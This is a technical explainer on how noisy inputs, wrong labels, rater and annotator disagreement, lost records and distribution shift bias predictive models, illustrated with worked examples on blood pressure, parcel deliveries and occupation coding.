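Recording who the rater was helps only if raters differ in lasting ways. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, sorted the causes of disagreement in preference data into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as vague tasks or differing tastes in style, not from simple noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many recorded choices express no real preference. Knowing the rater would help little with those choices.

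Anonymous choices cannot settle the matter, for the same reason that the firm's records cannot divide the 0.21. If raters split evenly between two answers, everyone may be guessing, or half may firmly prefer each. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show that asking the same person twice separates the two cases. Code the choices as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between raters in their average choice, which is the average squared bias in the law of total variance. Then

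(disagreement between two raters) − (disagreement of one rater with themselves) = τ/2

If everyone is guessing, both rates are 50% and τ is 0. If half the raters firmly prefer one answer and half firmly prefer the other, the rates are 50% and 0%, and τ is 1. The researcher only needs to know that two choices came from the same rater. The result assumes that, for a given rater, the second choice is independent of the first, so a rater who remembers their earlier answer would make τ look too large. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on synthetic data.

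Real raters are often inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer in 68.0% of 75 cases. If every choice were equally uncertain, this would mean that people picked their usual favourite about 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, but it suggests that choices still vary considerably even when the rater is known.

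### Giving the model the rater

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) apply the inequality for extra inputs to this case in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. If 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other, a chatbot that cannot tell the two groups apart can please at most 51% of people, while one that knows each person's preference can please everyone. Their model learns one set of answer features for all raters and a separate set of weights for each rater.

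The model was tested on simulated users who each liked or disliked 13 properties of a text, such as its length. After seeing ten choices from a new user, it predicted that user's other choices correctly about 70% of the time. The simulated users never contradicted themselves, so the Bayes error given the user was zero and the error of about 30% was all excess risk. Real users sometimes contradict themselves, so a better model could remove less of the error.

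Barreto and colleagues also find the drawback seen in the morning-and-afternoon example. If all raters agree, a model that distinguishes between them gains nothing and may need more data. Their bound on the gap between training loss and true loss shrinks to zero only with more raters, not with more comparisons from the same raters. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a new person. But that data set would have only one choice per person, so it could not show whether the raters' differences last.

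Newer data sets do record who chose what. *PRISM-X* (2026) lists two: PRISM, which links ratings to detailed profiles of the participants, and Community Alignment, which has 233,000 comparisons from five countries. *PEARL* (2026) reports that the average ratings of PRISM's 1,395 users had a standard deviation of 11.5 points on a scale from 1 to 100. Some of that variation arises because some users score more generously than others, a difference that cancels out when one person compares two answers.

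*PEBS* (2026) reports that a reward model trained on PRISM without rater identities predicted 64.00% of the choices of people it had not seen. That figure alone is not enough to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the missing identities, from people's own inconsistency or from the model's failure to learn f(y|x). Repeated choices from the same participants would help separate the first two.

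## Errors in the recorded inputs and labels

Recorded inputs can be wrong. People misremember what they ate, and clerks mistype postcodes. Labels can also be wrong, as when a delivery driver logs "recipient out" for someone who was at home.

The target distribution is the conditional distribution the user wants to predict from. The training distribution is the conditional distribution the available data follow, which a model would learn from unlimited data of that kind. The difference between the two distributions, or between their means, is the data-induced bias. A learner cannot remove this bias by averaging, because it is the same in every training set collected that way.

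### How a noisy input adds variance

Let Z be the clean input and X the recorded version of it. Suppose that X carries no information about the output Y once Z is known. For example, a person's usual salt intake may affect their blood pressure, but a slip in reporting it does not. Then f(y|x) averages f(y|z) over the clean values that could lie behind x, just as it does for a missing input, and the law of total variance gives

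σ²(x) = E[Var(Y|Z) | x] + Var(E[Y|Z] | x)

The second term is the extra variance, which is zero only if the best forecast from the clean input is the same for all cases with the same recorded input.

Martin and Elster (2021) point out in *Errors-in-Variables for deep learning* that neural-network regression can miss this second term. If the network represents a function of the clean input, and its noise parameter covers only the scatter of the output around that function, then neither includes the uncertainty that comes from feeding the network a noisy input.

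The error in a recorded input can depend on the outcome. Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, give the example of patients who describe their history after falling ill and recall more than healthy people do. Their recorded history contains information about the outcome, so it can predict it better than an accurate history would. This is a form of leakage, because no such record exists before the illness.

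### A worked example

Nutrition researchers usually want a person's long-term average intake, but they have only what the person reports eating on a day or two. Suppose they predict blood pressure from salt. Measure both from their averages, in units that make the numbers simple:

- usual intake Z has variance 1
- the reported intake is X = Z + U, where the error U has variance 1
- blood pressure is Y = 2Z + e, where the noise e has variance 1

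Z, U and e are independent and normally distributed. With the clean input, the best prediction is 2Z and the Bayes risk is 1.

Half of the variance of X comes from the error, so when the reported intake is one unit above average, the expected usual intake is only half a unit above average. Thus E[Z|x] = x/2 and μ(x) = 2 · x/2 = x, so the best slope on the recorded input is 1, not 2. The variance of Z given x is 1/2, so the extra term is 2² × 1/2 = 2, and the Bayes risk rises from 1 to 3.

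Statisticians call this flattening attenuation. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (2025) gives the same factor of one half when the input error is as large as the spread of the input, and describes the result as a bias. The model is biased for people with a given usual intake, but not for people with a given reported intake. Among people whose usual intake is 3, the average blood pressure is 6 and the average prediction is 3, so the model underestimates their blood pressure. Among people who *report* 3, the average blood pressure is 3, which is what the model predicts.

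A model with slope b has an expected squared error of (2 − b)² + b² + 1 on noisy inputs and (2 − b)² + 1 on clean ones. This gives four cases:

| | Clean inputs at use | Noisy inputs at use |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on clean inputs (slope 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Fitted on noisy inputs (slope 1) | 2 | 3 |

The error of 5 equals the variance of blood pressure in the whole population, so a perfect model of the clean relationship does no better on noisy reports than predicting the average for everyone.

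### When correcting the slope helps

A large statistical literature shows how to recover the slope of 2 from noisy data. This correction lowers the error from 2 to 1 if the model will receive clean inputs, but raises it from 3 to 5 if the inputs will be noisy.

*Challenges for Predictive Modeling With Neural Network Techniques* (Spicker, Nazemi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard argument for not correcting errors in the inputs, which is that a reported value is an error-free measurement of itself, so the analyst can predict the outcome directly from it. The paper adds the condition that the errors must follow the same distribution when the model is used as in the training data.

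Tests of correction methods can hide this condition. *A general algorithm for error-in-variables regression modelling using Monte Carlo expectation maximization* reports that two corrected models predicted much better on new data than an uncorrected one. But its score compares the fitted and true coefficients on the same test inputs, so input error at use doesn't affect the result. This is the case in the left-hand column of the table, where correction should predict better.

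In medicine, the quality of measurement often changes between study and clinic. Researchers may average several blood pressure readings taken under standard conditions, while a busy doctor takes one. Luijken and colleagues simulated such changes for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, with about half of the simulated patients having the event. When the only change was more random error at use, the average Brier score worsened from 0.204 to 0.257, slightly worse than the 0.25 from forecasting 0.5 for everyone. When the inputs were instead noisier at fitting than at use, the score improved slightly, from 0.230 to 0.220, but the forecasts were far too close to 0.5.

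The forecasts stopped being calibrated in both cases. Luijken and colleagues attribute this to the mismatch rather than the error itself, since a model fitted and used with the same noisy input stayed calibrated. Similarly, in the blood pressure example, the predictor with slope 1 is calibrated on noisy reports, even though its risk is 3. A developer who knows roughly how much noisier the clinic's measurements will be can estimate the effect on performance in advance. *Quantitative prediction error analysis to investigate predictive performance under predictor measurement heterogeneity* proposes doing so as part of validating a model.

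### More reports or more people

Collecting data from more people brings the fitted slope closer to 1 but leaves the Bayes risk at 3. Averaging several reports from each person lowers the Bayes risk. With k reports per person, the error in the average has variance 1/k, the variance of Z given the average is 1/(k + 1), and the Bayes risk is 1 + 4/(k + 1), which is 2.33 for two reports and 1.8 for four.

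Suppose researchers can collect 1,000 reports. If they take one from each of 1,000 people, the expected squared error of a fitted line is about 3.006, of which 0.006 comes from estimating the line. If they take two from each of 500 people, the error is about 2.34. Spicker and colleagues reach the same conclusion for neural networks by a rougher argument, in which one part of the error shrinks with the number of reports per person and another with the number of people. Dietary studies often have thousands of people and at most two reports from each, so it is usually more useful to reduce the first part by collecting more reports per person.

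The benefit depends on collecting the extra reports when the model is used, as well as when it is fitted. Recording more days at use than at fitting helps in this example, although Spicker and colleagues say it brings no advantage. A line fitted on two-day averages has slope 4/3, and its error falls from 2.33 to 2.04 when it receives three-day averages. A line refitted on three-day averages would reach 2.00.

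Noisy inputs also make a neural network's training loss even more misleading. A network that memorises its training cases can bring that loss close to zero with or without the noise, but the noise raises the lowest risk it could achieve on new people.

### From a noisy input to a missing one

If the reporting error had variance s² instead of 1, the best slope would be 2/(1 + s²) and the Bayes risk would be 1 + 4s²/(1 + s²). As s² grows, the slope goes to 0 and the risk to 5, which is the risk of predicting without the report. Gruber and colleagues note that an omitted input is the limiting case of a badly measured one.

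On the way to that limit, the coefficients on other inputs pick up part of Z's effect. Suppose the researchers also record, without error, how often a person eats in restaurants, W, which has variance 1, a correlation of 0.5 with Z, and no effect of its own on blood pressure. With the clean Z in the model, the coefficient on W would be zero. With the noisy X it is 0.57, and using W lowers the Bayes risk from 3 to 2.71. With no report at all the coefficient is 1. All of these coefficients are right for prediction, but 0.57 is not the effect of restaurant meals on blood pressure, which is zero.

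Input error can also change the shape of the relationship. If blood pressure were flat up to a certain salt intake and then jumped, the average blood pressure at each reported intake would follow a smooth curve, because people near the threshold would report values on both sides of it. A family that contains f(y|z) therefore need not contain f(y|x). Linear relationships with normal errors, as in the example, are an exception.

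### Wrong class labels

Now let Z be the true class and Y the recorded one, with 1 standing for "out". The courier firm wants P(Z=1|x), but its records follow P(Y=1|x). Every recorded 1 is either correct or false:

P(Y=1|x) = P(Y=1, Z=1|x) + P(Y=1, Z=0|x)

The correct ones are all the true absences except those that a driver logged as 0:

P(Y=1, Z=1|x) = P(Z=1|x) − P(Y=0, Z=1|x)

Putting the second line into the first gives

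P(Y=1|x) = P(Z=1|x) + P(Y=1, Z=0|x) − P(Y=0, Z=1|x)

The model learns the true probability, plus the probability of a false 1, minus the probability of a false 0. The last two terms are the data-induced bias.

Suppose drivers press the wrong button on 10% of deliveries, whether or not the recipient is in. At the example address the recipient is out with probability 0.3. A delivery is wrongly recorded as "out" with probability 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and wrongly recorded as "in" with probability 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, so the recorded probability of "out" is 0.3 + 0.07 − 0.03 = 0.34. In general, a flip rate of c turns a true probability p into c + (1 − 2c)p, a bias of c(1 − 2p). The bias is zero at p = 0.5 and moves every other probability closer to one half. Gruber and colleagues give the example of 0.80 becoming 0.74.

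Mislabelling people at home and people who are out at the same rate therefore still biases the forecast, because more people are at home than out. For the two kinds of error to cancel at this address, drivers who log 10% of the people at home as "out" would have to log 23% of those who are out as "in". The second figure depends on the share of people at home, so it varies between addresses.

Recording more deliveries does not help, because the average of the logs converges to 0.34. Testing on held-out records doesn't expose the problem either. When scored against the logs, a forecast of 0.34 has an expected Brier score of 0.2244 and the true probability of 0.3 has a worse one of 0.2260, so the firm would reject the better forecast.

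The difference matters near a decision threshold. At the earlier prices for lockers and failed deliveries, the £1.20 locker is worth using when the recipient is out more than 20% of the time. The logs record a recipient who is out 15% of the time as out 22% of the time, so the firm pays for a locker it doesn't need.

If the firm knew the flip rate, it could recover the true probability, (0.34 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.3. It could estimate the flip rate by checking a sample of deliveries against a reliable source, such as doorbell cameras. *Risk functions with outcome measurement error* studies corrections of this kind for medical outcomes and finds that their performance depended on the size of the checked sample. Without a check, a recorded 0.34 at one address could mean a true 0.3 with 10% flips or a true 0.34 with none. Records from many addresses can still bound the flip rate. If it is the same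 everywhere and below one half, no recorded probability can be lower than the flip rate, so an address with 4% recorded absences shows that drivers err at most 4% of the time.

### When the most probable class survives

A firm that needs only a yes-or-no answer is in a better position. Rearranging the formula for equal flip rates gives

recorded probability − ½ = (1 − 2c)(p − ½)

For any c below one half, the recorded probability is on the same side of one half as the true one, so the most probable class and the best classifier stay the same. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) describes this property, which theorists call immunity. It also holds with more than two classes if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones. With ten classes, the true class then remains the most common label until annotators are wrong 90% of the time.

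The label errors slow learning. Zhu and colleagues define a relative signal strength, which for two classes is the recorded probability's distance from one half divided by the true probability's distance from one half. Here it is 1 − 2c, or 0.8. In their bounds, the part of the excess error that shrinks with more data is larger by a factor of 1/0.8. That part shrinks as one over the square root of the number of deliveries, so the firm needs about 1.6 times as many deliveries to offset the increase.

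Errors that depend on the input can be much worse. Suppose that at large blocks of flats the recipient is out 40% of the time, and drivers who cannot find the right door log "out" for 30% of the recipients who are in. The recorded probability of "out" is 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.58. The model learns to answer "out" and is wrong 60% of the time, whereas answering "in" would be wrong 40% of the time. If a tenth of all parcels go to such blocks, the firm's error rate is 2 percentage points above the Bayes error, and more logs of the same kind will not close the gap.

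Zhu and colleagues prove that this is a general limit. If labels can be misleading on a tenth of the inputs, any method that learns from those labels alone will, on some two-class problem, have an error rate at least 5 percentage points above the Bayes error. Training on the noisy labels as if they were clean guarantees an excess of at most 10 points, plus a term that shrinks with more data, provided the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels. So without outside information, elaborate corrections cannot do much better in the worst case than ignoring the noise. The result concerns only the choice of class, and a firm that needed probabilities and ignored the noise would get 0.34.

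### Errors in a numeric output

Errors in a numeric output need not change its conditional mean. Suppose drivers tap "delivered" a little early or a little late, and the error averages zero at every address. Then E[Y|x] = E[Z|x], and the firm still learns the right mean. With a 0/1 label, the errors average zero only if the two kinds happen to balance, because an error can only raise a true 0 or lower a true 1.

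Timing errors do increase the spread. If they are independent of the delivery time and have a standard deviation of 18 minutes, their variance is 0.09, and the variance of the recorded times at the example address is 0.40 + 0.09 = 0.49. If the errors are also normally distributed, the time within which 95% of parcels arrive appears to be 3.69 hours instead of the true 3.57, so a firm that promises this quantile quotes a time 7 minutes too late. If drivers log all their parcels at the end of the round, the errors do not average zero, and the mean would be wrong too.

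### What a majority vote discards

Many data sets get their labels from annotators, people who look at an input and choose a class. Since annotators make mistakes, developers often ask several to label each case and keep the most common answer.

A majority vote works well when there is one true answer and annotators make errors independently. Suppose the firm asks three annotators whether the parcel in a photo is damaged, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time, and among photos with a true damage rate of 0.3, the bias in the labeled rate falls from 0.04 to 0.011. If the damage is on the side the camera didn't capture, all three annotators will make the same mistake and the vote will not help.

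Taking a majority vote does harm when the differences between annotators are part of what the model should predict. Suppose the firm screens customer reviews and wants to know how likely a reader is to find a given review rude. If 70% of readers would, a single annotator says "rude" 70% of the time, which is the right probability. The majority of three annotators says "rude" 78% of the time, and the majority of 25 does so 98% of the time, so adding annotators moves the labels further from the probability the firm wants.

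Voted labels also distort evaluation. In *natural language inference*, a common test for language models, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a sentence pair on which people split 62%, 25% and 13% among these three answers. A model that gives the leading answer a probability of 0.62 counts as underconfident when scored against the majority label. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) proposes adjusting a model's probabilities to match the annotators' full distribution instead of the vote.

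Developers can avoid the loss by training on every vote or on the soft label, the share of annotators who chose each class. With log loss the two have the same optimum, because the average loss over the votes equals the loss on their shares. They can still train differently. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) found in *Same Target, Different Basins* that individual votes worked better on an image data set when each image had only a few votes. In the theoretical model that Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022) analyze in *How many labelers do you have?*, methods that use every label learn faster than those that use aggregated labels and can more easily produce calibrated probabilities, but only if they describe correctly how people label. Learning from aggregated labels is more robust.

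### Labels from the same person

Labels from one annotator are not independent draws. Some people are stricter than others, and their habits affect everything they label.

Suppose annotators differ in how often they call a certain kind of review rude. The average rate is 0.3, and the standard deviation between people is 0.1. If 1,000 different people each label one such review, the estimated average has a standard error of 0.014. If five people label 200 each, the variance of the estimate is

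0.01/5 + 0.20/1000 = 0.0022

and the standard error is 0.047. The 1,000 labels are worth about 95 independent ones. Even unlimited labels from the same five people would leave a standard error of 0.045, because the estimate would still depend on who the five were. A developer who treated the labels as independent would report less than a third of the real uncertainty.

Gruber and colleagues also note that annotators who choose their own cases may pick the ones they find easy, which can bias the model. They add that a model that takes the annotator as an input needs enough labels from each person to estimate that person's habits.

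### When no label is the true one

The bias formula for labels assumes that each example has a true class Z. Someone can open a parcel to check whether it is damaged, but there may be no true answer to whether a review is rude.

Researchers increasingly treat disagreement of the second kind as information. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) defines noise as unwanted variation that obscures the true label, and signal as disagreement that arises when people must draw on their own beliefs and experiences. It places tasks on a spectrum between the two. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) counts a label as an error if the annotator had an invalid reason for it, such as carelessness or a misread instruction.

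If disagreement among annotators is signal rather than error, it belongs to f(y|x). When 70% of annotators would label an input "rude", a forecast of 0.7 is then correct and does not express uncertainty about a hidden fact. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues on this basis that soft labels are the right training target, and that this explains their known benefits, such as better calibration. The argument depends on the disagreement being signal. If a photo shows a parcel that is either damaged or intact, a 70–30 split among annotators estimates how people answer, which may differ from the probability of damage.

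Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, try to find out from data which case applies. They treat a label as a measurement that depends on the item's difficulty and the annotator's lasting tendencies and momentary slips. For tasks without a shared truth, they add each annotator's own stable reading of the item. They tested the framework on 500 sentence pairs that four annotators had labelled and explained in writing. Two months later, the same annotators judged all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

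Ambiguous items had nine times the odds of error when labels were compared with the consensus, though this is partly an artifact, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to identify ambiguous items. But when annotators later judged their own labels, they were less likely to reject those they had given to ambiguous items, so they seem to have had reasons for them. In a model of who accepted whose labels, the variance was 1.16 between judges, 0.94 between items and 0.23 between particular pairs of labeller and judge.

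Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe this task better than a single shared one, but the evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. Items account for a large share of the variance, as we would expect if there were a shared truth, and differences between judges may only mean that some people are more lenient. The pairs include each annotator judging their own work, which could explain part of the variance between pairs. Chew and colleagues call the result evidence, not proof, since two annotators may also agree because they share a shortcut or the same training. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) likewise finds stable differences between annotators, but it uses the same data set and the same four annotators.

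A more cautious approach is to leave open, for each data set, whether variation in labels is signal or noise. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) does not class it as wholly one or the other. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, use annotators' backgrounds to separate the two, removing labels that look like spam and keeping disagreements between groups of annotators. Their method recovered the ground truth better than standard aggregation on synthetic data, where they knew which disagreements were real.

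The same label can contain both signal and noise. Suppose 30% of readers would, on reflection, call a review rude, and annotators press the wrong button 10% of the time. If Z is the answer a randomly chosen annotator would stand by, the bias formula applies unchanged, and the recorded share of "rude" labels is 0.34. Annotators do make such slips. In Chew and colleagues' data, a typical annotator later rejected about 7% of their own labels, with a confidence interval from 2% to 21%. Asking people twice helps to measure these slips, as it does for preference data.

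The developer must also decide whose answers f(y|x) should describe. Suppose 40% of younger readers and 20% of older ones find the review rude. If the firm's customers are split equally between the two groups, the share of customers who find it rude is 0.30. If four fifths of the annotators are younger, the share among their labels is 0.36, a data-induced bias of 0.06, even though every annotator answered sincerely and recorded the answer correctly.

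## Lost records and changed conditions

A data set can give the wrong probabilities even when every entry is correct. Some cases may be missing, or conditions may have changed since the data were collected. Both problems make the training distribution differ from the target distribution, and more data of the same kind will not fix either one.

### The bias factor

Let R = 1 if the firm kept a complete record of a visit, and R = 0 if it lost all or part of the record. Most statistical software drops incomplete cases by default, and a model trained on the rest learns f(y|x, R=1). By the definition of conditional probability, this is

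f(y|x, R=1) = P(y, R=1|x) / P(R=1|x)

The numerator is the probability of the output y times the probability that a visit with this output leaves a record. Therefore

f(y|x, R=1) = [P(R=1|y,x) / P(R=1|x)] · f(y|x)

Gruber and colleagues call the ratio in brackets the bias factor. It is above 1 for outputs that drivers record more often than average at that input, and below 1 for the others.

Suppose drivers log 50% of visits when the recipient is out, because a failed visit takes longer to write up, and 90% when the recipient is in. At the example address they log 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.78 of all visits. The bias factor for "out" is 0.5/0.78 = 0.64, so the true probability of 0.3 appears as 0.19 in the logs.

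That is just under the 20% at which the £1.20 locker becomes worthwhile, so the firm now sends the driver to the door, at a true expected cost of £1.80. Testing on held-out logs also makes the forecast look better than it is. The forecast of 0.19 has an expected Brier score of 0.155 on logged visits but 0.222 over all visits to this address, where the lowest expected score any forecast can reach is 0.21.

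Label errors at equal rates don't change which class is most probable, but lost records can. In this example, the losses multiply the odds of "out" by 0.5/0.9, so a recipient who is out 60% of the time appears in the logs as out 45% of the time. The model predicts the wrong class whenever the true probability of "out" is between 0.5 and 0.64.

### When lost records do no harm

The bias factor equals 1 for every output exactly when

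P(R=1|y,x) = P(R=1|x) for every y

Recording must be independent of the output given the input. The recording rate can be low and can differ between addresses. If drivers log 90% of visits to near addresses and 10% of visits to far ones, regardless of the outcome, the model still learns the right f(y|x) at both, though more slowly at the far ones.

Statisticians usually sort missing data by three other labels. Data are missing completely at random if the chance of a gap depends on neither the input nor the output. They are missing at random if it depends only on values that the researcher did observe. They are missing not at random if it depends on the missing values themselves. None of these labels matches the condition for an unbiased model. Suppose the true probability of "out" is 0.3 and the firm trains on complete records only:

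| What goes missing | Usual label | Share "out" in complete records |
|---|---|---|
| A random fifth of all visits | Completely at random | 0.30 |
| The distance, more often on long trips | Not at random | 0.30 |
| The distance, in 50% of visits when the recipient is out and 10% otherwise; the outcome is always known | At random | 0.19 |
| The whole visit, at the same rates | Not at random | 0.19 |

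In the second row, whether the distance is missing depends on the distance itself, but not on the outcome among trips of the same length. Gruber and colleagues say that data missing not at random imply a bias nobody can specify, but this row is an exception by their own condition. In the third row, whether the distance is missing depends only on the outcome, which the firm always knows, so the data are missing at random and the complete records are still misleading. "Missing at random" and the condition are equivalent if the firm always knows the distance and only the outcome can go missing.

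The label "missing at random" is still useful for repairs. In the third row, the firm can count how many absences lack a distance, work out the two rates and correct for them, but it has nothing to count in the fourth row.

### Weighting and imputation

Weighting corrects for lost records by dividing each surviving record by the rate at which its outcome is recorded. If 50% of absences and 90% of presences are recorded, a logged absence counts as 2 visits and a logged presence as 1.11. Out of 1,000 visits to the example address, the logs hold about 150 absences and 630 presences, which the weights restore to 300 and 700. The firm needs to know the recording rates to do this, because a logged absence share of 0.19 could also come from a true share of 0.19 with equal recording rates.

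If a dispatch list shows that drivers logged 78% of visits, the firm can bound the true probability. It is 0.15 if the recipient was in on every unlogged visit, and 0.37 if the recipient was out on all of them. That range includes 0.20, so the firm still can't tell whether to use the locker.

To do better, the firm needs a variable W that it knows for every visit, logged or not, and that explains the link between recording and outcome:

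P(R=1|y,x,w) = P(R=1|x,w)

Gruber and colleagues suggest using paradata, the by-products of data collection such as time stamps. Weather could serve the same purpose for delivery times. Suppose drivers log 90% of deliveries in dry weather and 45% in rain, regardless of how long the deliveries take. Rainy deliveries then make up a third of the log instead of half, and the logged mean is 2.33 hours instead of 2.5. The firm can look up past weather in a public archive and give each rainy record twice the weight of a dry one, which brings the mean back to 2.5. The model does not need the weather as an input, so the firm can still quote times a week ahead, before it knows the weather.

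This correction assumes that, in the same weather, drivers are equally likely to log quick and slow deliveries, which we cannot confirm from the logs. It also assumes that drivers log some deliveries in rain, because weighting the records cannot make up for a kind of delivery that has none.

Imputation fills each gap with a prediction from the values that are present. It assumes that lost values follow the same pattern as recorded ones in otherwise similar cases. If the firm trains a model on its logs and uses it to fill in the outcomes of unlogged visits, the model marks 19% of them as "out", when the true figure is 68%. The proportion of "out" in the completed data set is still 0.19.

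If the outcome affects which distances go missing, a good method for imputing them has to use the outcome. That is fine in a study that only estimates a relationship, but Gruber and colleagues warn that in prediction it often leaks the outcome into the inputs. The firm also won't have the outcome when the next parcel arrives.

### A checklist from survey research

Survey researchers trace such defects with a framework called total survey error. It lists the points, from the plan to the finished statistic, where what researchers have can differ from what they wanted. Measurement errors arise when a question doesn't capture the intended concept, people answer it inaccurately, or processing adds mistakes. Representation errors arise from whom the survey could reach, whom it sampled, who failed to respond, and how the result was later adjusted. In the firm's data, a wrong button press is a measurement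 error, an unlogged visit is nonresponse, and parcels that customers collect from the depot are a gap in coverage.

The framework does not quantify these errors, and Gruber and colleagues admit that it is hard to build into a statistical model. They value it because it draws attention to errors that occur together. A driver in a hurry may skip some logs and press the wrong button on others, and a firm that corrects only for the skipped logs will give extra weight to the faulty ones.

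### When the conditions change

A model can also go out of date. Let Z stand for everything unrecorded that affects the output. The conditional distributions in the training data and at the time of use are then both averages over Z:

f_train(y|x) = Σ p_train(z|x) · f_train(y|x,z)

f_use(y|x) = Σ p_use(z|x) · f_use(y|x,z)

If p(z|x) and f(y|x,z) both stay the same, so does f(y|x), and the firm can use its model in the new setting without bias. Statisticians call this transportability. If either changes, f(y|x) will usually change too, which many researchers call concept shift.

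Suppose the firm learned to predict 2.5 hours for the example address when it rained on half of all days, and then a dry season brings rain on only 20% of days. The new mean is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 2.2 hours. The law of total variance gives a new limit of 0.12 + 0.16 = 0.28. The old prediction is 0.3 hours above the new mean, so its expected squared error is 0.28 + 0.3² = 0.37.

| Conditions at use | Best prediction | Lowest possible error | Error of the old model | Avoidable error |
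|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain on 50% of days, as in training | 2.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Rain on 20% of days | 2.2 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.09 |
| Rain on 80% of days | 2.8 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Rain on 50% of days, new bypass saves half an hour | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

In the dry season the model's error falls from 0.40 to 0.37, but it is now 0.09 above the lowest error any model could achieve. A manager who watches only the model's error would miss this gap.

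A change in how often it rains alters p(z|x), while the bypass alters f(y|x,z). A firm that records the weather and predicts 2 hours for dry days and 3 for rainy ones has nothing to relearn when the climate changes, and in the dry season its error falls from 0.15 to 0.12. The bypass would still make its predictions wrong. Gruber and colleagues suggest building a model that works everywhere by adding variables until f(y|x,z) is the same in every environment. They concede that this has little practical value, because people rarely know all the variables and would struggle to measure them.

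Old data cannot reveal the avoidable error, because a random split gives the training and test cases the same distribution and so tests the model only under the old conditions. Haußmann and colleagues count this kind of shift as epistemic uncertainty that more data from the original setting does not reduce. A little new data can help a lot. Predicting with the average of just four dry-season deliveries gives an expected squared error of 0.28 + 0.28/4 = 0.35, which is lower than the old model's, however many deliveries that model was trained on.

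A change in how outcomes are recorded can also look like a change in the world. If a redesigned app cuts wrong button presses from 10% to 2%, the logged probability of "out" at the example address drops from 0.34 to 0.308, even though recipients are out as often as before.

### When only the inputs change

If the firm starts delivering to a different mix of addresses, p(x) changes but f(y|x) may stay the same, which researchers call covariate shift. In that case the best prediction at each address stays the same, but the lowest achievable average error changes because some addresses are harder to predict than others. If the recipient is out with probability 0.3 at one address and 0.8 at another, the overall Bayes error is 0.25 when the two receive equal numbers of parcels and 0.29 when nine parcels in ten go to the first.

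Covariate shift also changes how much each estimation error adds to the average score. Suppose the firm has 1,000 past visits to the first address and 10 to the second, and uses the observed share of absences at each address as its forecast. If new parcels go to the two addresses in the same proportions as before, the excess Brier score averages 0.0004. If half the parcels go to the second address, it averages 0.008, about 22 times as much. The total score still improves, from 0.210 to 0.193, because absences at the second address are easier to predict.

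Gruber and colleagues give the example of a photographer who trains a model on labelled animal photos from European cities, plus some from a zoo, and then uses it on safari photos. The annotators saw only the photos, so the same photo should get the same labels wherever it was taken. In theory, distribution shift is therefore not a concern. But a model trained on few elephant photos will have high estimation error for elephants, and it will have learned nothing about zebras if there were none in the training data.

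The argument that f(y|x) is the same for the city and safari photos holds if y is the label annotators would give the animal, but not if y is its species. Suppose a blurred picture could equally well show a dog or a jackal. If dogs outnumber jackals 99 to 1 among the city photos, the animal is a dog with probability 0.99. If jackals outnumber dogs 9 to 1 on the safari, that probability is 0.1. Annotators who don't know where the picture was taken will label it the same way in both places.

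### Occupation coding

Many surveys ask people to describe their job in their own words. Trained coders then assign each answer one of hundreds of occupation codes. The input is the text, often just a job title, and the output is the code.

Massing, Wasmer and colleagues (2019), in *How Standardized is Occupational Coding?*, compared German coding agencies that had coded the same survey answers. Gruber and colleagues report that experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of codes, while two experts from the same institute agreed on about 71% or 84%, depending on the institute. If the institutes had the same f(y|x) and their experts worked independently, these rates would be equal, so some of the disagreement must come from differences between the institutes. Gruber and colleagues point to unwritten rules that coders learn from coworkers, and Massing and colleagues found that agencies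 differed even in which answers they classed as uncodeable.

A model trained on one institute's codes therefore gives biased predictions of another's. Which component has changed depends on what Z includes. If Z includes the institute, f(y|x,z) stays the same and only the mix of institutes differs, whereas if Z covers only the tasks people do in their jobs, f(y|x,z) itself differs. Under the first description, one possible remedy is to train on codes from several institutes and give the model the institute as an input.

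Automatic occupational coding tools do much worse on unfamiliar data. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Langezaal, van den Broek and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools assign the expert's code to 46–79% of answers from the data set they were trained on. On outside data, three of these tools scored 17%, 20% and 26%. Langezaal and colleagues attribute the drop to differences between data sets, such as the length and vocabulary of the answers, which would be covariate shift. But the outside data also followed other coders' conventions, and the two causes can't be separated using accuracy alone. The paper's own tool uses a language model and the classification's published index, with no expert-coded examples. It matched the expert code for 42.6% of 36,062 job descriptions, while human coders agree with each other 51–56% of the time.

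How much the disagreement matters depends on what people use the codes for, since a wrong code often belongs to a similar job. When Langezaal and colleagues used their codes to look up exposure to workplace hazards, the result was right 89.9–98.6% of the time. Massing and colleagues found that social status scores derived from such codes had a reliability of 0.82–0.90.

### Predictions that change the outcome

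The model itself can also change the conditions. A forecast of an epidemic can prompt measures that stop it, as *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes, and the forecast then looks wrong. Researchers call forecasts that affect what they predict performative. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) treats the effect as a distribution shift caused by deploying the model.

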